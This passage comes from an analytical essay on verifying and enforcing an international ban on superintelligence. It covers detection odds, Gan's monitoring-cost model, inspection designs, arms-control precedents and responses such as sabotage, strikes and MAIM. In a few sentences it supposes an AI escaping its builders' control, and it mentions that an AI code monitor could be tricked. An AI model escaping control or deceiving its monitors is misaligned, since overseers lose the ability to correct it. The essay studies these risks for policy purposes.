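| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | Almost certain |

The number of insiders matters as much as their loyalty. A project that needs thousands of engineers, builders and suppliers is hard to keep secret even if nearly all of them are loyal. A project that automates most of its research could manage with far fewer people. This may be the most worrying effect of AI progress on detection, and better AI would also shorten breakout time.

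Biopreparat is a reason not to assume a high value for *q*. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 16 years passed before a senior scientist defected and described it. Many of its workers knew only their own part, and the Soviet Union made it very hard to leave. Their chances of talking were also correlated, because they all faced the same police. However, an engineer who believed a superintelligence project might kill everyone, including his own family, would have a stronger reason to report it than most weapons scientists have had.

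Interviews could help if they covered enough people, but they would be less useful if staff could lie undetected. Reliable lie detectors would solve this problem, and AI Futures Project lists them among the technologies it wants to accelerate. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detection could also be abused. A government could use it to find dissidents or whistleblowers.

### The yearly chance of detection that a ban needs

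Working backwards from the response window gives the yearly chance of detection that inspectors need:

| Response window | For a 90 per cent chance | For a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21% a year | 37% a year |
| 3 years | 54% a year | 78% a year |
| 1 year | 90% a year | 99% a year |

The five historical programmes had, on average, a 14 per cent chance of being found each year. That is a little below the 21 per cent needed with a ten-year window, and inspectors with better access and modern satellites might well do better. With a one-year window, inspectors would have to find nearly every project in its first year, and none of the five cases suggests they could.

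People who expect covert projects to be slow can be less worried about imperfect detection than those who expect a quick breakout. The disagreement about how much a chip shortage slows research therefore matters as much here as any disagreement about satellites or spies.

Assuming the same chance of detection every year probably overstates the chance of finding a project over longer periods. The risk of exposure is likely to be highest while the project is moving chips and building its site. If it survives the first two or three years, auditors and satellites may have little new to find, and each further year helps mainly by giving insiders more time to talk. Inspectors who started with a 21 per cent yearly chance of finding the project would then be unable to sustain it for ten years unless they kept their human sources and rechecked old sales records as new evidence came in.

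## How does a shorter breakout time change the inspections needed?

The shorter the breakout time, the faster inspectors have to find a secret project. Breakout time can also shrink while an agreement is in force, so inspections that were adequate when it was signed may be inadequate two years later, even if nobody has cheated.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this problem in a single-author preprint in November 2026. He chose most of the inputs for illustration, so his dates are not forecasts of how long a real agreement would last. The model is still useful because it includes breakout time, the cost of inspections and the parties' willingness to pay for them in a single calculation.

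### How much monitoring deterrence takes

In Gan's main example, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly continues development, it catches up with the paused leader after 12 months, and Gan treats that as the moment the leader loses its position. The leader can respond only by restarting its own programme. The example assumes a restart takes no time, so the response window is also 12 months.

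Monitors find evidence of cheating at random moments, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If the response window lasts *w* months, the chance of at least one finding within it is:

**detection probability = 1 − e^(−m × w)**

Monitors who average one finding every 20 months have a 45 per cent chance of catching a cheat within 12 months, but only 26 per cent within six.

With Gan's payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The formula gives 32 per cent when m × w is 0.383, so deterrence requires:

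**m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w**

Halving the breakout window doubles the monitoring needed. A 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring this slow can still deter cheating because, in this example, a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over compliance, while an exposed one loses 1.5.

The parties must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Gan sets its cost to each country at 27 × *m*, in the same units as the payoffs. An agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so neither would pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Of that 1.5, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from savings on AI development. The most monitoring they would buy is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

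An agreement works only if deterrence costs no more than that:

0.383 ÷ w ≤ 0.0556

**w ≥ 6.89 months**

Gan calls 6.89 months the critical window. If the window is shorter than that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The pause stops research but not chip deliveries. Gan assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, or quadrupling each year, and Plan A's cap on chip production allows the same growth. Under his square-root rule, research capacity then doubles every year. A follower that starts to cheat in the second year is still as far behind, but it can use many more chips to catch up.

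| Month in which cheating starts | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, when the breakout time falls below 6.89 months. By month 24, deterrence requires twice as much monitoring as at the start. After subtracting the burden of this monitoring, each country's payoff would be 0.70, which is less than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

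A fixed inspection standard can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose inspectors promise to find any violation within a year, and the follower starts cheating in month 12. If they find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower had already caught up after 8.6 months. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or ending the pause earlier.

The parties could also slow the growth in chips. If computing capacity doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If capacity stopped growing, added chips would no longer shorten the window. The MIRI draft lets the two leading powers cap chip production, so it could keep the window steadier than Plan A would, although secret advances in algorithms could still shorten it.

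### What else changes the date

Gan varies the other assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |

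The 31.8 is where Gan's calculation stops applying, because after that the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

Each month the leader takes to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A government may therefore gain more by spending money on the ability to act within a week than by spending the same amount on additional inspectors.

Verified safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises the agreement's value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

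### Rivals who are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower's own research proceeds as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. The follower catches up within a year only because it can copy the leader's methods. Copying helps less as the gap closes, since there is less left to learn.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, because it would have more chips than the leader had when making its last six months of progress. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, below the follower's 4.4 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

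If two countries are exactly level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so the window as Gan first defines it is zero. He then considers how large a lead that country needs for the lead to be decisive. If six months of progress is enough, no agreement is worthwhile at his baseline cost. If 12 months is needed, an agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if 18 months is needed, until month 22.8. People who expect a small lead to be decisive should therefore also expect to need far more monitoring.

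These cases may be more realistic than the main example. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. That is half of Gan's 12 months and below his critical window.

### From deterrence to assurance

All of these figures are for deterrence. At the deterrence threshold, a cheat still has a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection within the window. If the parties want to hold the chance of a successful breakout to a tolerated level β, Gan's formula becomes:

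**m ≥ ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ w**

Suppose they will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of missing a violation throughout a 12-month window. They then need 0.25 findings a month (the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, divided by 12), which is about eight times the deterrence level and 4.5 times the most they would pay for. Monitors would have to find a violation after four months on average, instead of the 31 months that is enough for deterrence.

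The parties would pay for this much monitoring only if its unit cost fell from 27 to about 6, or if the gain from the agreement rose from 1.5 to about 6.7.

The gain is small in Gan's example partly because he assumes that governments give survival a value of 1 and sole control of the technology an additional 4. He says that these numbers are not based on evidence. Many governments would presumably put survival first. Raising only the value of survival, to about 18.5, would make the agreement valuable enough to justify a 5 per cent standard.

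But the same formulas would then make compliance worth 18.2 and a successful breakout only 17.2, so neither government would want to cheat. They also wouldn't want to answer a breakout by racing, because racing would be worth 11.5 and waiting 14.6. A government that feared extinction this much would be easy to deter, but its own threat to restart would not be believable, so it would need some other response to a rival that feared extinction less.

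Gan finds the same problem when he uses the risks from the Plan A team's scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

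### What the model treats as decisive

The largest assumption in the model is that a country loses its position when a rival overtakes its paused programme. In the main example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But after restarting, the leader still builds the first AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If all that mattered was who built this AI first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and the 12-month window would be too strict.

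The assumption is more reasonable if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for cyberattacks, or if an AI somewhat more capable than today's best could escape control.

Gan's model leaves out several other things that matter to inspectors. Every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms or arguments about secret evidence. The chance of a finding is the same every month, even after a project has stopped construction and chip purchases. The parties never renegotiate, though Gan says repeated renewals could make cooperation easier because each side would have more to lose.

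If the breakout time halves and everything else stays the same, inspectors need to find a violation twice as fast.

### How often inspectors would have to look

Findings per month are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into the average time that monitors may take to find a violation. This table keeps Gan's payoffs and applies his two formulas to other windows:

| Response window | Average time to a finding, for deterrence | Average time to a finding, for a 5 per cent chance of a successful breakout |
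|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13 years | 20 months |
| 1 year | 31 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 11 weeks | 10 days |
| 1 week | 18 days | 2 days |

To meet the 5 per cent standard, monitors must take, on average, no more than a third of the window to find a violation, because findings arrive at random and some take much longer than the average.

Regular visits can do better if inspectors are good at finding violations. If each visit were certain to reveal a violation, one visit per window would be enough, provided that the response took effect in time. If each visit has an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing it, inspectors need five visits per window to reduce the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. They would have to come every ten weeks for a one-year window and every six days for a one-month window. For a one-week window, they would have to come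 every day and a half, so it would be simpler to station an inspector there permanently.

### Matching access to the window

No treaty sets a schedule for AI like the IAEA's timeliness goals for uranium. The following match between windows and access is an inference from that arithmetic and from published proposals:

| Response window | Access needed | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Remote sensing and declarations | Satellites, chip registers, records on request, interviews, rewards for whistleblowers |
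| Months | Periodic inspection | Chip counts, cameras, short-notice visits, checks on past computing |
| Weeks | Continuous monitoring and resident inspectors | Inspectors on site, live data from chips, access to code and staff |

If the breakout time is years long, slow verification methods have time to work. Scher, of MIRI, lists 28 ways to check on AI research (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). One is to make organisations keep records of their meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over selected records when inspectors ask. He thinks this would be easier to introduce than resident auditors, and probably more acceptable, but would give weaker evidence. Another is to pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

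If the breakout time is only months, inspectors need to be at the data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could immediately start counting chips and setting up cameras to check that none are removed. The owner would also keep a record of the jobs its chips had run, and inspectors would rerun a sample of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. This is meant to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

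Periodic inspections are more useful if inspectors can arrive unexpectedly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state may not refuse. As Scher points out, no state has ever requested one. States may be reluctant to do so for political reasons, so it would be risky for a ban to rely on challenge inspections if the breakout time were only a few months.

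If the breakout time were only weeks, inspectors would have to detect violations as they happened. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a regime that detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants chips to report on their use during training, and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for resident inspectors, since it has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

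AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the most intrusive proposal, "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the buildings, question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use, but could not change anything. The proposal needs no new technology, since many companies already record most of this for their own purposes. Its supporters think it would let governments enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

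A large declared data centre may need resident inspectors however long the breakout time to superintelligence is. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 100,000 H100s reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so an inspector who visited daily could miss the whole run. The MIRI draft would start with continuing access, because Scher and colleagues think robust checks on chip use probably need it.

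### Lengthening the window instead

Limits on equipment can reduce the need for inspectors, as the caps on centrifuges did in Iran. The MIRI draft would let inspectors impose another such limit by requiring slow connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. The owner would have to rewire the site before breaking out, and inspectors might notice that work.

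Laws can also lengthen breakout time. Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If the estimate is right, secret projects would have far fewer outside discoveries to draw on.

Better security also helps. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Plan A would do the opposite by making companies publish their algorithms. Open research makes cheating easier to notice, but it probably also gives the other parties less time to respond.

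### Where more inspections do not help

Resident inspectors can watch only the places they know about. If inspections at declared sites become strict enough, a cheat has more reason to use a secret one. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most likely to find them, but no government can make its spies succeed twice as fast when the response window halves.

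Research is even harder to monitor. Scher cites a study of the improvements used in two advanced models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Inspecting this kind of work more closely means surveilling people more closely. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal phones, lie detectors, search warrants and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression. A short response window would strengthen the case for these measures, but using them would make the ban harder for a free society to accept.

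Inspectors could limit the damage from secret research by checking approved training runs for new methods. A small secret team could not then test its discoveries on the large monitored clusters without exposing them, so it would have to rely on its hidden chips.

### What inspectors would learn

Giving inspectors enough access to reassure one country can expose the other's secrets. Coe and Vaynman made this argument about arms control in general, and Daley applies it to AI. His example is an agreement between the US and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

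This would matter less if forbidden and permitted work took place in separate buildings. Missile silos are easy to count partly because nobody uses them for anything else, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between silos and fermenters because they are big and visible, but the same cluster may run a chatbot and analyse intelligence on the same day.

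He thinks these problems can reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which gives the state more reason to fear spying. Better AI speeds this up because it can extract more secrets from the same records, including old records that the other side has kept.

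A shorter response window worsens the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because inspectors have to work inside the computer room instead of at the gate. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not lost secrets. If lost secrets raised that cost by more than about 74 per cent, neither country would find deterrence worthwhile, even at the start of his main example.

The inspections that a short breakout time requires could also shorten it further, unless the parties limited what inspectors took away. An inspector who reads a company's code learns how its models work, and if he passes this on, his government can catch up faster.

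AI Frontiers replies that companies' secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack computers. This is a fair answer to people who worry mainly about trade secrets, but it does not address military work on the same chips or help a government that hopes to stop the leaks. If the reply is right, a secret project could also obtain its rivals' methods, which would shorten breakout time.

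### Checks that protect secrets

The usual technical answer is to design checks that reveal only whether a party is complying. Daley calls this property "filterability". An inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust them. He says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a government determined to defeat it.

One published design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, would disclose only information the parties had agreed on in advance. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Engineers could add the system to existing hardware, in principle with parts already on sale. But someone would still have to guard and inspect the equipment, because the owner could otherwise wire it wrongly. So the design would limit what inspectors learn more than it would reduce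 the need to have them on site.

Scher suggests a similar approach to monitoring research, in which an AI reads all of an organisation's code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would need to know that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

These methods are not ready. The author of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would be confident of substantially slowing secret training at monitored sites if at least one of three things worked:

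- a proof of what the chips had done that covered more than 95 per cent of their computation or memory;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes;
- recomputing the chips' outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 per cent of their capacity remained for hidden messages.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

The 95 per cent figure may be enough to slow a training run, but preventing one is much harder. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s can prove what it did with 95 per cent of its computing. At 40 per cent of rated speed, the remaining 5 per cent could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, five times the MIRI draft's limit. The parties might tolerate that much unverified computing if the breakout time were years, but if it were weeks they would need either a better proof or an inspector beside the machines.

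*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years. Most of the other methods it describes also need years of development. It argues that physical access can often replace the missing technology in the meantime. A ban signed soon would therefore have to start with its most intrusive inspections, before the parties had learned to trust each other.

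### Do graver weapons get stricter inspections?

A short breakout time might make governments more willing to accept the inspections it requires, if they accept more inspection when the danger is greater. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested part of this idea with a database of 31 arms control agreements at Uppsala University. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100, based on features such as the number of checks, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically.

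Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. But there were large exceptions:

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

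The Biological Weapons Convention scores only slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases in Antarctica, even though biological weapons can kill enormous numbers of people. The Open Skies Treaty scores above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, although it covers surveillance flights.

Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow could demand strict inspections because they had the same reasons to want them and the same ability to insist. This explanation fits the three highest scores, but not the Iran deal, which opened only one side's nuclear sites to new inspections. Iran agreed to the deal under heavy sanctions, so pressure can sometimes get a country to accept one-sided inspections.

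The scores are only a rough guide. The team produced them during a two-day research event and chose how much weight to give each feature. The scores also measure how many verification provisions a treaty has, not whether those provisions would catch cheating. Still, the Biological Weapons Convention's low score does not depend on the exact weights, since that treaty has no inspectors.

A ban led by the United States and China would have some of the symmetry of the Cold War treaties, but it would also need to cover every other country able to build a large data centre. Wan and colleagues find that agreements among many states have weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. For advanced AI, they expect governments to accept reporting rules and inspections triggered by particular events more readily than deep access to systems and training data. Those measures would be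 suitable if governments had years to respond to a violation, but not if they had only weeks.

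## Could a detected violation be stopped in time?

Only governments can stop a violation that inspectors report. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection – What?" in Foreign Affairs. He thought the debate about a nuclear test ban focused too much on catching violations and too little on what would happen next. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts 2001) quotes his warning that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

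*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study by Iklé (1960), lists the possible reactions to a detected violation. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically. It may also take military measures to restore the position it would have had without a treaty, or go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He also doubted that restoring the no-treaty position would deter anyone, since a cheat would reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the deterrence formula, a cheat who loses nothing by getting caught has R equal to C, so only certain detection would deter him. Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to show that it would go further and accept the cost of a larger arms build-up.

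### Why a government may prefer to doubt

Iklé's example of a government that ignored a violation was Britain in the 1930s. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, later admitted that fear of losing an election had stopped him from saying that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles.

Senator Malcolm Wallop, an opponent of SALT II, argued in a 1983 article that a leader who declares a violation must then propose a remedy, which will probably cost more and frighten voters more than further talks. Politicians who staked their reputations on the treaty will also look foolish. Wallop added that it never seems a good time to accuse the other side, because negotiations might still succeed, and that each ally can use the others' hesitation as an excuse for its own. The national security adviser recommended the article to President Reagan, and it survives in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's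 *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

Wallop wanted to discredit arms control in general, but his reasons apply to any treaty a government badly wants to keep. Declassified documents also show that American leaders sometimes hid other countries' nuclear violations. They did this when they thought that the violator's progress was irreversible and that news of it would encourage others to cheat. A nearly finished superintelligence project might meet both conditions, although a government that kept quiet about it would give up any outside help in stopping it.

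A country that accuses another of a violation may not be believed, even by its allies. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this episode and later ones left allies chronically doubtful of American evidence. He adds that they may have found it easier to argue about the evidence than to help punish the accused.

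Governments are more willing to act against a violation that threatens them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. A superintelligence that would escape its builders' control endangers every state, so all of them should want to help stop it. But a government that expects only a shift in power between the United States and China might not help.

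### How long governments have taken

A response has three stages: confirming the violation, deciding what to do and acting. Few records time each stage separately, but some cases give a rough idea:

| Case | Main source of delay | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Soviet nuclear tests above the agreed limit | Confirming | About 13 years (1977 to 1990) |
| Iran's open breaches of the 2015 deal | Deciding to use force | Nearly 6 years (July 2019 to June 2025) |
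| Iraq and North Korea in the 1990s | Making sanctions and diplomacy work | Nearly 10 years, with the outcome still in doubt in 2001 |
| Syria's reactor | All three stages | About 6 months in 2007, from photographs to an Israeli air strike |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | All three stages | 2 weeks in October 1962 |

The first case shows how politics makes violations harder to confirm. Wallop claimed that American geophysicists relaxed their method of estimating Soviet yields in 1977 because the old one kept producing unwelcome results. Hafemeister, who worked on the same question, thought politics had biased the official finding in the opposite direction.

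The slow cases probably exaggerate how long a response to a superintelligence project would take, since governments have less reason to hurry when a weapons programme is slow. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 required a faster response. An American spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October, Kennedy announced a blockade eight days later, and Khrushchev agreed to remove them on 28 October. But this case involved unusually clear photographs and an opponent who backed down.

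If a government seized a declared data centre to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs in 2025, training would take five months on 100,000 H100s or one month on 500,000. A response as fast as the one in Cuba would interrupt the five-month run, but one as fast as Israel's would come a month after it ended. The finished model would probably not be a superintelligence, so the parties might still have time to act, though they would have to find every copy of it.

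Governments can save time by agreeing on the procedure in advance. The book's draft treaty sets deadlines of hours and days, which would speed up confirmation of a violation. Deciding how to respond is harder to speed up, because no treaty clause can make a president order an attack. In Gan's model, each month of delay before the leader resumes its own programme shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

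### Stopping a project that is already running

The mildest response is to demand access. If inspectors get in, they can determine whether there is a violation and perhaps switch off the machines. A refusal to admit them is also evidence of a violation. But a violator can keep training while it negotiates. The Iran deal allowed 24 days to resolve a dispute over access. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 80 times the MIRI draft's limit. A demand for access would therefore need to come with a demand to shut the site down until the dispute is resolved.

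Sanctions take longer and work best on a project that still needs to import something. If a violator already has its chips and power supply, sanctions might do little until the chips wear out. Iklé expected them to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and thought the injured country would find them hard to sustain. They have sometimes helped. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited them with pushing its leaders towards the 1994 nuclear agreement, though North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Sanctions might work against a secret AI project that needs ten more years, but if the violator seizes a data centre, they are mainly useful as a threat made before the seizure.

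Sabotage can start sooner if intelligence agencies have prepared for it. An attacker might corrupt the training data, introduce errors into the calculations or damage the cooling system. Subtle sabotage could waste months of computing before the owner noticed, and might avoid a public confrontation. But sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

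A military strike on a data centre destroys the chips, which are slow to replace if the other parties control the supply. It does not destroy knowledge, and it may not destroy the model, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Once somebody has copied the model to a hidden site, the attackers must find that site too. A strike is therefore most useful before training ends. It may also end inspections, as happened in Iran.

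The last option is for the other country to resume its own development. This was the natural response to a Soviet breach of an arms treaty, because more American missiles could offset more Soviet ones. For AI, resuming development could stop a rival from gaining a monopoly if the other country caught up in time. But it would not stop the rival from building a superintelligence, and it would start a second project that might also build one.

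Suppose each project that reaches superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of losing control of it. If there are two projects and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 51 per cent. If both use the same flawed methods, their failures would tend to coincide and the total risk would be lower, but it would still be at least 30 per cent unless competition made the projects safer. Resuming development is therefore a reasonable response for a government that fears a rival's victory, but not for one that fears loss of control.

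However, a state can respond to a violation without committing the same one. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts points out that it would not rebuild its arsenal in response to Russia's cheating on the treaty banning them. It preferred other military means, such as defences and conventional force. For a ban on superintelligence, the equivalents are sabotage and strikes.

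### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that such threats already restrain the great powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start by secretly degrading training runs and, if necessary, bomb data centres.

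The argument depends on sabotage being comparatively easy. There are good reasons to think it is, at least for the largest projects, which need big buildings, a lot of electricity and thousands of machines working together for months. The owner has to protect all of this, but an attacker may only need to disable the power supply or recruit one engineer.

Under MAIM, rivals have to act against a project before it succeeds, based on their judgement of where it is heading. Under its Cold War namesake, mutual assured destruction, retaliation comes after a nuclear attack. Strategists call the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment.

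Denial requires knowing where the project is. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and a government that expected sabotage would have reason to bury its AI projects or spread them over several sites. A defender of MAIM can reply that a large underground data centre takes years to build, and that rivals could notice and attack it before it opened. This argument is persuasive for a project with a million chips, but less so for one small enough to fit in an existing tunnel. If inspectors or spies find 90 per cent of projects in time, and sabotage stops 70 per cent of those, rivals will stop only 63 per cent of the total.

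It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, and a training run that Washington considers routine may look to Beijing like a bid for dominance. A state could cross its rival's red line because it didn't know where the line was or didn't believe it existed. The rivals could announce a line, such as AI systems doing AI research without human direction, but they would still need to know whether someone had crossed it. That requires much of the verification that an agreement would provide. Leaving the line vague may make states more cautious, but it may also make them hurry to finish before anyone attacks.

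The most serious objection is that an attack on a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. Under MAIM, states would therefore start with covert and limited measures, which the victim can accept without losing face. Whether the later steps are worth the risk depends on how dangerous the project is. If it has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a strike has a 70 per cent chance of stopping it, the strike removes 14 percentage points of risk. The strike then makes sense only if the chance that it starts an equally terrible war is below 14 per cent. A government that believed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could justify a much greater risk of war, but its rival might doubt that it held this view and ignore the threat.

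### Force under the MIRI draft

The enforcement provisions of the MIRI draft also end in sabotage and force, but they start from an agreed rule that any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is a violation, whoever carries it out. MAIM needs no treaty and lets every state keep developing AI up to an uncertain point. Under the draft, an attacker could point to a specific breach and to steps that the accused state had accepted in advance. This should make the red line clearer and might make retaliation less likely.

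The draft's supporters want a state's refusal to cooperate to count heavily against it. In a post on cheating, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team imagines frightened leaders warning a state that they may destroy its AI infrastructure if it refuses monitoring. He calls this "verification at gunpoint". It would save time because the coalition could act on a refusal without first proving that a forbidden run was under way. But it would also put states at risk of attack for protecting military secrets, a common reason for refusing inspections.

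He argues that leaders would go to such lengths if they believed superintelligence would probably kill everybody. This is plausible when the ban is signed, because leaders who didn't believe that would be unlikely to sign. But the ban might have to last for decades, and their successors would be bound by it but might not share the fear. Iklé's remark about short memories applies here too.

Enforcement also depends on who violates the ban. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress dangerous projects elsewhere. Weak states and criminal groups would have trouble resisting both countries. When a reader asked about drug cartels, MIRI compared the problem to keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and pointed to controls on chip smuggling and to the small number of people with the necessary skills.

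But if the United States or China is the violator, it could use its veto on the Executive Council to block a collective response, and the other would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power. The MIRI draft would then carry the same risk of escalation as MAIM. Roberts was somewhat hopeful about joint action in 2001 because the worst violators of the time, Iraq and North Korea, were not great powers. That reason does not apply to this ban, because the United States and China are its most capable potential violators as well as its main enforcers.

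### Terms that buy time

If governments cannot be relied on to act within weeks, the drafters can try to make breakout take years. Several terms would help, and each acts on a different part of the breakout time:

| Term | What it lengthens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips in existence | Assembling chips, training and further research | Loss of useful AI, and compensation for owners |
| Chips gathered in known sites | Assembling chips in secret | Owners lose control, and the sites become easy to seize or attack |
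| Computers within the other side's reach | Training and research after an open breakout | Dependence on the host country and the rival |
| Training limits that fall over time | Training, as methods improve | More kinds of ordinary computing need inspection |
| Limits on research | Finding methods and further research | Lost discoveries, and surveillance of researchers |

Gathering chips helps mainly against covert breakout. The post on cheating offers a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the MIRI draft's inventory, though "nobody knows". A hidden project would need four years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 10,000 of them, but only one month with 500,000. A thorough first inventory could therefore delay such a project more than almost anything the parties did later. The hidden stock should then shrink as chips wear out, if nobody can replace them.

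Concentrating chips at a few large sites is much less useful against an open breakout, and may even speed one up, because a government can seize those sites more easily than thousands of small ones. But it helps the other parties respond, since they know exactly what to disable or bomb.

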